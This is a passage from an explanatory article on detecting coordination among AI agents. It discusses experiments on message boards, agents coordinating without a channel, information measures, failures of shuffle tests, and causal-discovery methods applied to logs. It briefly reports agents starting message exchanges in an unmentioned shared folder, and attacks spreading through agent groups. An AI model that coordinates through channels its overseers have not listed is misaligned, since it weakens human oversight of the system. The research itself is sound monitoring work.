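A further result addresses that weakness. In some groups the five copies had no functions in common, but the agents didn't know this at the start. With 16 tests per function, groups of Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before reading one from a peer, whether or not they shared functions. After reading one, they posted another 31.8 if they shared all their functions and 7.7 if they shared none. The groups differed only after the agents had read each other's messages, as we would expect if the content of the messages affected them.

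An agent can post a message without influencing any other agent. Agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 mostly solved their tasks alone and then posted a summary. When they had 16 or 32 tests per function and shared all their functions, no other agent read any of these summaries. An observer who counted messages would have seen communication between agents that weren't coupled.

Eichhorn and colleagues also replaced the board with a shared folder that the prompt didn't mention. Agents on several models began to exchange messages there when the folder contained a fictitious agent's request for data, but none tried when it was empty. OpenAI's agents started boards without such a request, perhaps because there were so many agents. If one agent in a thousand would write the first message, ten thousand agents would produce about ten first messages, while a small experiment would probably produce none.

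### Agreement without a channel

Agents that cannot exchange anything may still converge by predicting each other. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to make the same choice without communicating can often succeed by picking the most obvious option, such as heads when calling a coin.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 16 models and 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to answer. Others would get a reward only if their answer matched another participant's, or only if it differed. The table shows how often two participants chose the same answer.

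| Pair | Simply answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures the kind of shared habit that training produces. A fixed habit would give the same figure in all three columns, so the changes across each row must come from something else. Models chose 1 only 5.8% of the time when simply asked to name a positive number, but 78.8% of the time when rewarded for matching the other player's choice. In their written reasoning for the matching task, they mostly discussed what the other player would choose or which answer stood out.

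The table probably understates how strongly the models respond to a reward for matching. The prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, but the plain prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the plain prompt, agreement between copies fell to 45%. Compared with this lower baseline, the reward for matching has a larger effect and the reward for differing has a smaller one.

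Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves, without communication. They told every model that the other player ran the same model. Their benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. If $a$ is the players' joint payoff, $N$ the payoff at the worst equilibrium in which both play alike, $O$ the best possible payoff and $W$ the worst, the score is

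$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a\ge N,\\[2ex]\dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a<N.\end{cases}$$

Consider a game with two equally good options that pays only if the players match. Two players who flip coins score 0 on average, and two copies that always choose the first option score 1. If the game pays only when the players differ, the same two copies score −1. A model can therefore do very well at matching and very badly at differing without predicting what its copy will choose. Several of the smaller models came close to this pattern, with positive scores when matching paid and scores below −0.5 when differing paid.

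Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in both kinds of game, and Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that rewarded different choices. Neither habit nor prediction alone can explain that. In a game with two options, two copies that follow the same rule and receive the same prompt will differ at most half the time, however they randomise. A score near 1 therefore requires some difference between the copies. One copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2, and those labels would be enough if the prompts included them.

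The smaller models did much worse in teams of two or three agents, and most scored below the benchmark when each agent had three options. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two stronger models in teams. They also didn't test a comparison group that was unaware it was playing against copies, so we can't tell from their results whether knowing this helped.

Other experiments suggest that telling models they face an identical copy helps very little. Ballestero and colleagues found that it raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that it could do harm. In one of their games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to the second player with a light, but the two have no agreed code. They gain 10 points for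 a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also reveal the animal, which guarantees 5 points. GPT-5.2 revealed it about 75% of the time. When told that the other player was an identical instance, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself in this game because its copies shared the habit of using the light to mean "cat". That code was arbitrary, and it failed with models that interpreted the light the other way. GPT-5.2 seemed confident that a copy of itself would understand it, but this confidence was misplaced.

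### Is mutual prediction a coupling?

Suppose two copies of a model are trying to name the same city, and an engineer forces the first to answer "Tokyo". The second copy's answer won't change, because it receives no information about the first copy's answer. It was predicting what a copy would normally say, and that prediction is now wrong. By the test that defines a coupling, the two copies are not coupled. Their usual agreement comes from common causes, namely the model, the question and the reward. Prediction is part of how those causes produce the same answer in both copies.

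The second copy's choice still depends on the first's in the sense that a model with different tastes would have led both to say "Paris". But changing the model that both copies share is a change to the common cause. Prediction would involve a coupling if the second copy had access to something specific to the first, such as its code or its past choices. Changing the first copy could then change the second through that information.

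Mutual prediction isn't a coupling, but it can be mistaken for a secret agreement more easily than a fixed habit can, because it responds to incentives. Isolating the agents won't stop it. Using different models helps, as the fall from 27% to 8% in the last column of the table suggests. Randomness also helps. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies agreed 12% of the time. That is less than half the rate when copies were trying to differ, but still three times the rate for people.

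## Do statistics of group behaviour show real coordination?

METR's investigators could trace influence between OpenAI's agents because they had the messages and could see who read them. Many logs record only what each component did and when. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, argues that such records can be enough to tell a coordinated group from a mere collection of agents. His method measures the information in the agents' behaviour and compares it with the same measurement on shuffled data. It detects real patterns, but it can't distinguish agents that adapt to one another from agents that respond to the same signal.

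### Measuring shared information

The formula for mutual information gives the reduction in uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

In the retailer's case, someone who doesn't know whether B erred has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and learning whether A erred removes 0.19 bits of it. The formula is symmetric in X and Y, so it doesn't show a direction of influence.

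*Transfer entropy* uses time to add one. It measures how much Y's current state helps to predict X's next state, for someone who already knows X's current state:

$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_{t+1};\,Y_t\mid X_t).$$

Suppose agent A chooses "high" or "low" at random each minute, and agent B repeats A's choice a minute later. The transfer entropy is one bit from A to B and zero from B to A. The choices and the transfer entropy would be the same if both agents were instead following a random price feed that reaches A at once and B a minute later, but then forcing A to choose differently would have no effect on B. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that people routinely describe transfer entropy as a measure of causality even though a shared driver can produce it.

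Riedl's main tool is *partial information decomposition*, which splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergistic}.$$

If two agents hold copies of one document, they provide redundant information about it. If only one agent holds it, the information is unique to that agent. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. For example, if two agents each flip a fair coin and the target is whether the coins match, you need to see both coins to learn anything about the target, so there is one bit of synergy. Neither coin affects the other, so synergy does not require the agents to influence each other. Redundancy doesn't identify the cause either, because two agents can hold the same information if they read a shared document or if one copied the other.

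*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains why the split is not unique. An analyst can measure what each source reveals alone and what both reveal together, but that gives three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the two amounts that the sources reveal alone. Researchers have proposed many others, and some of the properties they want from a definition are incompatible.

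The choice of redundancy rule can create synergy where we wouldn't expect any. Suppose two unconnected agents each repeat their own last choice 90% of the time. Each agent's current choice provides 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next choices, and together they provide 1.06 bits. We would call all of this unique information. The common rule instead counts 0.53 bits as redundant, none as unique, and the other 0.53 as synergy. The other redundancy rule in Riedl's paper gives the same result.

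### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. Each agent sees only its own past guesses and whether the group's total was too high or too low, and doesn't know how many agents there are. If all ten respond to the feedback in the same way, the total tends to swing between too high and too low, so the group needs agents that respond differently from one another.

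Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, a model from April 2025, under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and advised agents to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

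He converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target, then sorted these distances into a high and a low category. The *practical criterion* asks whether the group's error $V$ (its total minus the target) predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses $X_k$ do when their contributions are added up:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

Redundancy lowers this score, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it. The score can therefore be negative even when there is synergy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two identical sources contribute the same information twice. *Emergence capacity* is the synergistic information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses. Riedl took its median over all pairs in a group,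 and also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predict the next group error.

Estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high, even for random data. This raises most of these measures but lowers the practical criterion, which is one such estimate minus ten others. Zero is therefore a poor baseline, so Riedl used *surrogate tests*, which compare the real value with values from shuffled copies of the data. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, whatever the shuffle destroyed must have contributed to it. One shuffle swaps the guesses among agents within each round, which preserves the group's total but destroys any lasting difference between agents. The other reorders the rounds. According to the paper's appendix, it moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together, which keeps simultaneous guesses aligned but breaks up longer sequences.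 The main text describes it as preserving each agent's own dynamics, which a joint reordering would not do.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next group error (p) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Emergence capacity, strictest baseline (p) | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

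Riedl argues that no single measure would be enough, but that the measures together separate spurious coupling from useful synergy. Groups with the plain prompt show synergy over time, but their guesses give little information about where the group is heading. Personas give the agents stable differences. The theory of mind prompt adds a common direction, so the agents become both more distinct and better aligned. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often (p = 0.014 for the interaction).

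### What the feedback can explain

All ten agents receive the same "too high" or "too low", so the feedback is a common input. After "too high", most of them will guess lower, and their guesses will move together although none has seen another's. The feedback is also a channel between the agents because it depends on their total, so forcing one agent to guess higher can change what all ten receive and do next. The game's design therefore couples the agents, and the dispute is about whether they adapt to one another's roles or only respond individually to the feedback.

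Riedl found that under the persona and theory of mind prompts, three agents' guesses predicted the group's error no better than the best pair's did. He compares this pattern to mean-field coupling in physics, in which each particle responds to the average of the others and not to particular neighbours. The comparison is fair, but the same pattern would appear if each agent responded to the feedback in its own regular way.

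Riedl's best control is a baseline of simple agents that search by halving the range and ignore the others. Groups of these agents usually alternate between overshooting and undershooting the target, and they succeed only when it divides evenly among them. Riedl subtracted their behaviour from the real agents' and tested the remainder. The practical criterion was still above zero. For emergence capacity he used a stricter test, with three categories for the guesses instead of two, and only the theory of mind groups passed.

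That is the result most favourable to Riedl, but it isn't strong. If there were no effect under any prompt, at least one of three tests would reach p = 0.025 about 7% of the time. The result also depends on the baseline. When Riedl kept the three categories but removed only a straight-line trend, the plain and persona groups passed easily and the theory of mind groups failed (p = 0.99). He attributes that failure to sparse data and considers the search baseline the better test. His preference for that baseline is reasonable, because a straight line models a halving search poorly, but a robust effect would not reverse when the baseline changed.

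Emergence capacity can also be high when agents merely have habits. The two unconnected agents described earlier, which repeat themselves 90% of the time, have a measured synergy of 0.53 bits. Reordering both agents' choices together in blocks of two rounds breaks half of the links between successive rounds, which over a long record lowers the measured synergy to about 0.14 bits. A surrogate test would therefore find significant synergy between unconnected agents. The search baseline removes the behaviour of a simple searcher but not the habits of individual agents.

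The comparison between prompts is sounder because Riedl assigned the prompts himself. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's error only under the theory of mind prompt, and no hidden common cause can explain that difference, so the prompt's wording caused it. But this prompt also told agents to think carefully step by step, which the other prompts didn't, so the difference may not have come from thinking about other agents. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

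### How 600 weak results became one strong one

For the practical criterion, about 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 we would expect by chance. Yet the pooled test gave p < 10⁻¹⁶.

These figures are compatible. Riedl pooled the results with Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln p$ over all the groups. If every group had p = 0.25, none would be significant, but 600 such results would give a pooled p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, because p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. The low share of significant groups therefore does not refute Riedl's claim about groups on average, but it does mean that the test can rarely identify a particular group as coordinated. This limits its use for a company checking its own deployment, which usually has only one group.

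Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the shuffled data. If shuffling removes something that even uncoordinated groups have, each group's p-value will be slightly too low. Nobody would notice this in one group, but over 600 groups it would look like overwhelming evidence of coordination. The results for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that the shuffled data can be a poor match for uncoordinated groups. Almost the same share of its groups (3.3%) had p-values below 0.05, but the pooled p-value was 1. If the match were good, a pooled value so close to 1 would be about as surprising as one close to 0. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the real data contain redundancy, which lowers their score, and shuffling removes it.

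Only the practical criterion gave such a low share. About 32% of groups had significant emergence capacity, far more than chance would produce. However, emergence capacity is the measure that independent habits can raise, and the share of groups with a significant result was lowest under the prompt that Riedl credits with producing real coordination.

### Agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how badly a surrogate test can fail, using cases where the right answer is known. Their agents were small programs, not language models, and learned by trial and error in two games, one about contributing to a public good and the other a race in which the payoff depended on how many agents arrived together. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The agents chose at random in every round at first, then less and less often until about round 7,800, when the rate of random choices reached a floor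 of 2%. This is a standard way to train such agents.

They then paired agents from separate runs, so neither agent could have influenced the other, and tested each pair for transfer entropy against 200 shuffled copies of one agent's actions. A sound test would flag about 5% of these pairs. This one flagged all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and 1,999 of 2,000 in the race.

This happened because every agent's behaviour drifted during training. Suppose two unconnected agents each cooperate in 60% of rounds in the first half of a run and 20% in the second. Each cooperates in 40% of rounds overall, so if their actions were independent over the whole run, both would cooperate in 16% of rounds. Instead, both cooperate in 20% (half of 36% plus half of 4%). Seeing one agent cooperate suggests that the round came from the first half, when the other was also more likely to cooperate. Time is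 the common cause here, as the misleading passage was for the retailer. Shuffling one agent's actions over the whole run brings the figure down to 16%, so the real data look exceptional compared with every shuffled copy.

Transfer entropy already controls for the target's own current action, but one action reveals little about the stage of training. In the example, an agent that has just cooperated will do so again 56% of the time if the other agent also cooperated, and 44% of the time if it didn't. Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the test with plain mutual information, which also flagged every pair. Controlling for the actions of one or two agents from other runs didn't help either.

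The test flagged every pair of agents even when they drifted out of step because they started with different amounts of random choice or reduced it at different speeds. It also flagged every pair of simulated coin-flip sequences whose probabilities drifted, even in opposite directions. When the probabilities stayed constant at the same average, the test flagged 5.8% of pairs.

### Shuffles that keep the drift

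A common alternative is to shift one agent's record by some number of rounds, moving the rounds that run past the end to the beginning. This *circular shift* keeps the order of the agent's actions, apart from the break where the record wraps, so Papadopoulos and Psannis expected it to solve the problem. The test using it still flagged 100% of pairs in the public goods game and 98.2% in the race. The shift keeps the agent's drift but moves it to a different time. In the two-halves example, shifting one record by a quarter of the run lowers joint cooperation to 16%, the same as a full shuffle.

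The successful method divided the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffled one agent's actions only within each block. Behaviour changes little within a block, so the shuffled copies keep nearly all of the drift and lose only the round-by-round match between the agents. In the example, shuffling within each half would leave joint cooperation at 20%, so the real data would no longer look unusual. The false positive rate fell to 5.25% in the public goods game and 5.50% in the race. Discarding the first 8,000 rounds instead gave rates of 3.05% and 11.80%, respectively.

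A test can also have a low false positive rate because it rarely flags anything. To rule this out, Papadopoulos and Psannis added real links of known strength by making one agent copy the other's previous action in a small share of rounds. The table shows the share of 200 pairs that each test flagged in the public goods game.

| Rounds copied | Shuffle over whole run | First 8,000 rounds discarded | Shuffle within blocks |
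|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% |

The ordinary shuffle gives the same result with and without a link, so it is useless here. Shuffling within blocks detects fairly weak links but misses most of the weakest, so a negative result doesn't establish that two agents are independent. Block shuffling is also worse at finding slow influence, which can look like drift. When the influence changed gradually over training, block shuffling detected 43% of links, compared with 58% when the early rounds were discarded.

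The method has a more serious limit. In the public goods runs described so far, one learner played against a program with a fixed strategy. Papadopoulos and Psannis also put four learners in each run and again paired agents across runs. In this test, shuffling within blocks flagged 9.8% of pairs, discarding the early rounds flagged 8.2%, and adjusting the transfer entropy itself for the stage of training flagged 20.25%, all clearly above 5%. The four learners' behaviour was much less settled even after round 8,000, but Papadopoulos and Psannis did not identify what kept it changing. In a separate test with simulated sequences that drifted fast enough to change within a block, shuffling within blocks flagged 31.75%.

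A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, but its behaviour can still drift as its context grows. In Riedl's game, an agent that halves its range makes large changes early and small ones later. His time shuffle moves blocks around the game and keeps the order inside them. The method that worked for Papadopoulos and Psannis did the reverse. Riedl's shuffle doesn't preserve drift, so his protection against this error comes mainly from subtracting trends and baselines beforehand. He could check that protection by forming groups from agents that played in different games and counting how many groups his tests classify as coordinated.

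### When the log omits the shared driver

Shuffling within blocks works because the drift follows time, which almost every log records. But the retailer's misleading passage can appear for one order and not the next, so shuffling agent A's errors among neighbouring orders would separate them from the passages that caused them. The test would then show a link between A and B, no matter how small the blocks were.

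If the log omits the passage, improving the shuffle can't solve this. As with the two retailers' error logs, the records can be identical whether B copies A or both follow the price feed. Recording the feed would help only if A sometimes departed from it, because the engineer could then check whether B followed A or the feed.

A common cause can make agents look coordinated even when researchers measure their internal states instead of their behaviour. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* calculates mutual information between agents' internal states, on the theory that these reveal groups that behaviour alone would not. In one experiment it recovered three groups among twelve small networks. But the networks in each group received the same target as an input and no information about each other's actions. They had learned under a shared reward, but while they were acting, the common input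 was enough to make their internal states similar.

These statistics can still be useful as alarms. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) used a form of transfer entropy to detect attacks that spread through groups of language-model agents. In AutoGen, a framework for building such groups, their method caught 86.8% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 71.3% for a language model that read the full transcript. An alarm only has to distinguish attacks from normal operation, which does not require identifying which agents influenced which.

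Venkatesh and colleagues call their measure causal influence, but define it as prediction beyond what the target's own history provides. They say that adjusting for this history reduces false links due to shared prompts. It may, but the results from agents that never met show that such an adjustment can leave the effect of a common cause almost unchanged. CASPIAN also covers only pairs of agents with a known path between them, so it would miss a channel that nobody had listed, such as OpenAI's package cache.

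If the shared driver is unrecorded, a significant result is evidence that the agents' behaviour is related in a way that the shuffled data do not reproduce. This is a good reason to look for a channel between the agents or a common input, but it doesn't favour one over the other. Analysts can also establish that a prompt changed the group's behaviour by comparing the statistic across randomly assigned prompts, as Riedl did. To claim that one agent influenced another, they need an experiment or further assumptions, such as those behind algorithms that learn causal graphs from logs.

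## What causal discovery can recover from logs

*Causal discovery* algorithms are designed to infer a causal graph from records of a system that nobody has experimented on. If they worked on ordinary logs, an operator could tell coupling from a common cause without disturbing a live deployment. Researchers already build causal graphs from agents' logs. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentTrace, which builds one from the order of events and the messages and data that agents pass to each other.

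Such a graph shows the logged routes by which influence could have travelled. It doesn't establish that a message changed what its reader did, and it omits any channel or shared document that nobody logged. Causal discovery tries to fill those gaps using patterns of statistical independence in the log. In favourable cases, these patterns reveal a common cause that the log omits. In many others, there are proofs that no analysis of the log can give the answer, however long the log is.

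### How FCI works

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed FCI (*fast causal inference*), an algorithm that allows for unrecorded causes. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains it through PC, a simpler algorithm that assumes there are no unrecorded causes. Both start by connecting every pair of variables, then remove the edge between any two that are independent, either outright or with some of the other variables held fixed.

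The remaining edges have no direction yet. The first arrowheads come from common effects. Suppose a blown fuse and a dead bulb can each make a lamp go out. The two faults are independent, but once we know the lamp is out, finding that the bulb works makes a blown fuse more likely. In chains and forks, by contrast, the ends are correlated, and holding the middle variable fixed makes them independent. So if X and Z each have an edge to Y but none to each other, and the algorithm separated X from Z without holding Y fixed, then Y must be a common effect, and the algorithm puts an arrowhead at Y on both edges.

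In FCI's output, an arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end. An edge with arrowheads at both ends therefore means that neither variable causes the other and that an unrecorded common cause links them. A circle at a variable means that the data do not determine whether it causes the other.

If a log contains only two correlated variables, A and B, FCI leaves a circle at each end of the edge between them. Infinitely many graphs fit such a log, as Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013) point out in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, and many of them have no arrow between A and B. The two retailers with matching error logs were an example. To narrow down the graphs, the algorithm needs variables that affect one agent and not the other.

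### Two agents with logged seeds

Random seeds can play this role. Software generates a language model's random choices from a number called a seed. The retailer could draw a separate seed for each agent on each order and log it. The log then has four variables: two seeds and two outputs.

| Link between the agents | A's seed and B's output | B's seed and A's output | FCI's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
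| Common cause only | Independent | Independent | A ↔ B |
| A influences B | Dependent, but independent with A's output fixed | Independent | A → B, if FCI may assume that A can't affect its seed |
| Both | Dependent, even with A's output fixed | Independent | Arrowhead at B, circle at A |

If the shared passage is the only link, each seed is independent of the other agent's output, and the seeds are independent of each other. FCI removes the edges between these three independent pairs, which leaves a chain from A's seed to A to B to B's seed. It separated A's seed from B without holding A fixed, so A is a common effect and gets arrowheads on both of its edges. The same reasoning puts arrowheads at B. The edge between the agents therefore has an arrowhead at each end, which means they have a common cause that the log doesn't contain.

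If A influences B and they share no cause, A's seed predicts B's output, but only through A. FCI again removes the edge between A's seed and B, but this time only by holding A fixed, so A is not a common effect. B still gets its arrowhead, which rules out an influence of B on A. The mark at A stays open because the same independences would fit a graph in which A causes its own seed and a hidden cause links the agents.

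An engineer can rule out this graph because the seed existed before A produced anything. With that fact added, the algorithm returns A → B. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) describes Cooper's general rule that one variable known to come from outside the system, plus one conditional independence, establishes an unconfounded effect. FCI's original rules missed some conclusions that the independences support, but *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) added rules that recover all of them, so the need for outside knowledge is not a defect of FCI.

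A raw seed is an awkward variable because neighboring seeds, such as 41 and 42, have unrelated effects. A random draw whose effect is known would be better to log. The private number that Ezaki and colleagues put in each agent's prompt would be ideal, since it determined the agent's choice every time.

### Measuring influence when there is also a common cause

When the passage affects both agents and A also influences B, A's seed and B's output remain correlated even with A's output held fixed. If A erred even though its seed made an error unlikely, the passage was probably misleading, so B probably erred too. FCI then keeps an edge between A's seed and B, and its output doesn't show what links the agents.

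The engineer can still get an answer if she knows that A's seed reaches B only through A. Write B's output as $B = bA + R$, where $b$ is the effect of A on B and $R$ contains everything else that affects B, including the passage. The seed is independent of $R$, so Cov(seed, B) = $b$ Cov(seed, A), and

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{seed},B)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{seed},A)}.$$

Economists call a variable used in this way an *instrument*. It can distinguish the two retailers. Suppose a logged random draw makes A err on 25% of the orders in one half and 15% in the other. At the firm where B reads A's reply, B errs on 22.8% of the first half and 17.2% of the second. Dividing B's difference of 5.6 points by A's difference of 10 points gives 0.56, the true effect. At the firm where only the passage links the agents, B errs on 20% of each half, so the ratio is zero. The method needs about 800 orders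 in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the 5.6-point difference.

The ratio depends on several assumptions:

- The seed must change A's output noticeably. Otherwise the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the numerator become huge.
- The seed must share no cause with B's output. Seeds that software derives from the clock may fail this test, because the time can also affect B.
- The seed must have no other route to B. If some seeds make A write long replies that slow a server B also uses, the ratio will count this as an effect of A's errors.
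- The effect should be the same for every order. If it varies, the ratio is an average over the orders on which the seed changes A's output, provided that the seed never pushes A in opposite directions on different orders.

A log with good seeds records a small randomised experiment that the system runs on itself, so analysts can use it to answer questions that they couldn't answer from an ordinary log.

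### Real links that leave no trace

FCI also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. Suppose A and B are the amounts by which the two agents depart from the usual refund, and $U$ is the generosity of the shared passage:

$$A=U+e_1,\qquad B=U-0.5A+e_2.$$

$U$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and have variance 1. B follows the passage but takes back half of whatever A offers, so forcing A up by 1 lowers B by 0.5. The variance of A is 2, and therefore

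$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=\mathrm{Cov}(A,U)-0.5\,\mathrm{Var}(A)=1-1=0.$$

A hidden common cause of A and B can create a correlation that exactly cancels the one created by A's effect on B. If the variables are normally distributed, A and B are then independent, and FCI deletes the edge between them even though A affects B.

Spirtes and colleagues cite proofs that, in standard models, the parameter values that produce such exact cancellations have measure zero, so values picked at random would almost never produce one. Near-cancellations can still be hard to detect. If B took back 0.4 of A's offer instead of 0.5, the correlation would be about 0.11, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 600 records. Engineers also don't pick values at random. They often build one component to offset another. For example, a thermostat runs the heating harder in cold weather, which keeps the room's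 temperature nearly unrelated to how hard the heating runs.

Logging the seed $e_1$ would reveal the effect of A on B. The seed's covariance is −0.5 with B and 1 with A, and dividing the first by the second gives the correct effect of −0.5.

Components that always give the same answer as each other cause a different failure. Suppose the log records the passage, and the passage determines both agents' answers. Holding B's answer fixed also fixes A's, so the passage provides no further information about A's answer, and FCI removes the edge between the passage and A. It removes the edge between the passage and B for the same reason. The resulting graph links the agents to each other but not to the passage that determines their answers.

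A seed helps here only if it sometimes changes A's answer. If B still matches A when the seed changes A's answer, A must influence B. If the passage is so clear that no seed changes A's answer, the instrumental-variable ratio is zero divided by zero. If both agents approve every order, the logs contain no variation to analyse.

Selective record-keeping can also create false patterns in a log. Suppose two unrelated agents, A and B, each err on 20% of orders, and the retailer keeps only the records of orders on which at least one erred. In that log, B errs on 20% of the orders A got wrong and on all of the orders A got right. A longer log would contain the same false pattern. Agents that reply to each other create feedback, and Spirtes and colleagues warn that their assumption about how causes produce independence generally fails in populations with feedback. Even when every assumption holds,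 FCI is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited data, and Glymour and colleagues note that methods of this kind provide no confidence intervals for the graph.

### Influence and similarity in groups

Larger groups seem to offer more information, but they have problems of their own. The economist Charles Manski described one in 1993 and called it the *reflection problem*, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together may not know which causes the other's movements. Let $y_i$ be the output of agent $i$ and $x_i$ a recorded feature of its instructions, with group averages $\bar y$ and $\bar x$. Suppose that

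$$y_i=\beta\bar y+\gamma x_i+\delta\bar x+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the influence of the group's behaviour and $\delta$ the effect of the setting that its members share. In a large group the noise averages out, so $\bar y=(\gamma+\delta)\bar x/(1-\beta)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$y_i=\gamma x_i+\frac{\beta\gamma+\delta}{1-\beta}\,\bar x+\text{noise}.$$

A regression can estimate $\gamma$ and the fraction, but not $\beta$ and $\delta$ separately. If $\gamma=1$ and the fraction is 1, the agents may be giving the group's behaviour a weight of one half ($\beta=0.5$, $\delta=0$), or they may not be influencing each other ($\beta=0$, $\delta=1$).

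Manski considered influence from a group's average. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that records of who is connected to whom don't, in general, solve the problem. *Homophily* is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. If two people become friends because both love thrills, their friendship is a common effect of their two personalities. A study of friends holds the friendship fixed, which makes the personalities dependent, just as when a lamp is out, learning that the bulb works makes a blown fuse more likely. One friend's past behaviour then predicts the other's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for past behaviour or other recorded traits doesn't remove this dependence, and neither does assuming that all the relations are linear.

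In one-sided friendships, where only one person names the other, the named friend's behaviour can predict the namer's better than the namer's predicts the friend's, even when neither influences the other. Some researchers had hoped to use this asymmetry to detect influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with no influence at all, and the asymmetry appeared in about 77% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

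Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a common cause. In another simulation, people chose between two options by flipping a coin and then copied random neighbours, most of whom shared a fixed trait with them. The trait soon predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on them. Similarly, agents that run on one base model and mostly read each other's posts could copy a habit from one another, and an observer would attribute it to their training.

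The surest remedy is to record the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects either the ties or the behaviour. This is more realistic for AI agents than for people, because an operator can log each agent's model version, prompt and documents.

### A social network of chatbots

Chirper.ai is a social network whose users are all language-model agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzes 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents over a year. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents than others, and the similarity between connected agents' posts rose about sixfold in a year. Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents show strong social influence, though they describe the work as "descriptive rather than causal".

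Hashemi and Macy's first finding is homophily, and Shalizi and Thomas proved that influence is unidentifiable under that condition. The growing similarity between connected agents could come from influence, but also from changes in the models that run them. Around July 2023, a few months into the data, the platform moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones. If this made all the agents write more alike, connected pairs would have converged even without influence. Hashemi and Macy also found that a detector recognised the posts as machine-written more easily as the year went on. They suggest that interaction with peers reinforced the agents' style, but a platform-wide change of model would have the same effect. Comparing the trend in connected pairs with the trend in similar but unconnected pairs would be a useful check.

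Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tried harder to isolate influence in a second study of the platform, *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*. They scored how masculine or feminine each agent's language was each week, then tested whether an agent's score moved towards the average of its contacts, the agents it followed. They adjusted for stable differences between agents and for shocks that hit everyone in the same week. As an instrument for the contacts' average, they used the scores of accounts that the contacts followed but the agent did not. The instrumental estimates were significant in two of seven periods. In weeks 41–48, a rise of one standard deviation in the contacts' average was associated with a rise of 0.25 standard deviations in the agent's weekly change, compared with 0.05 in the ordinary regression.

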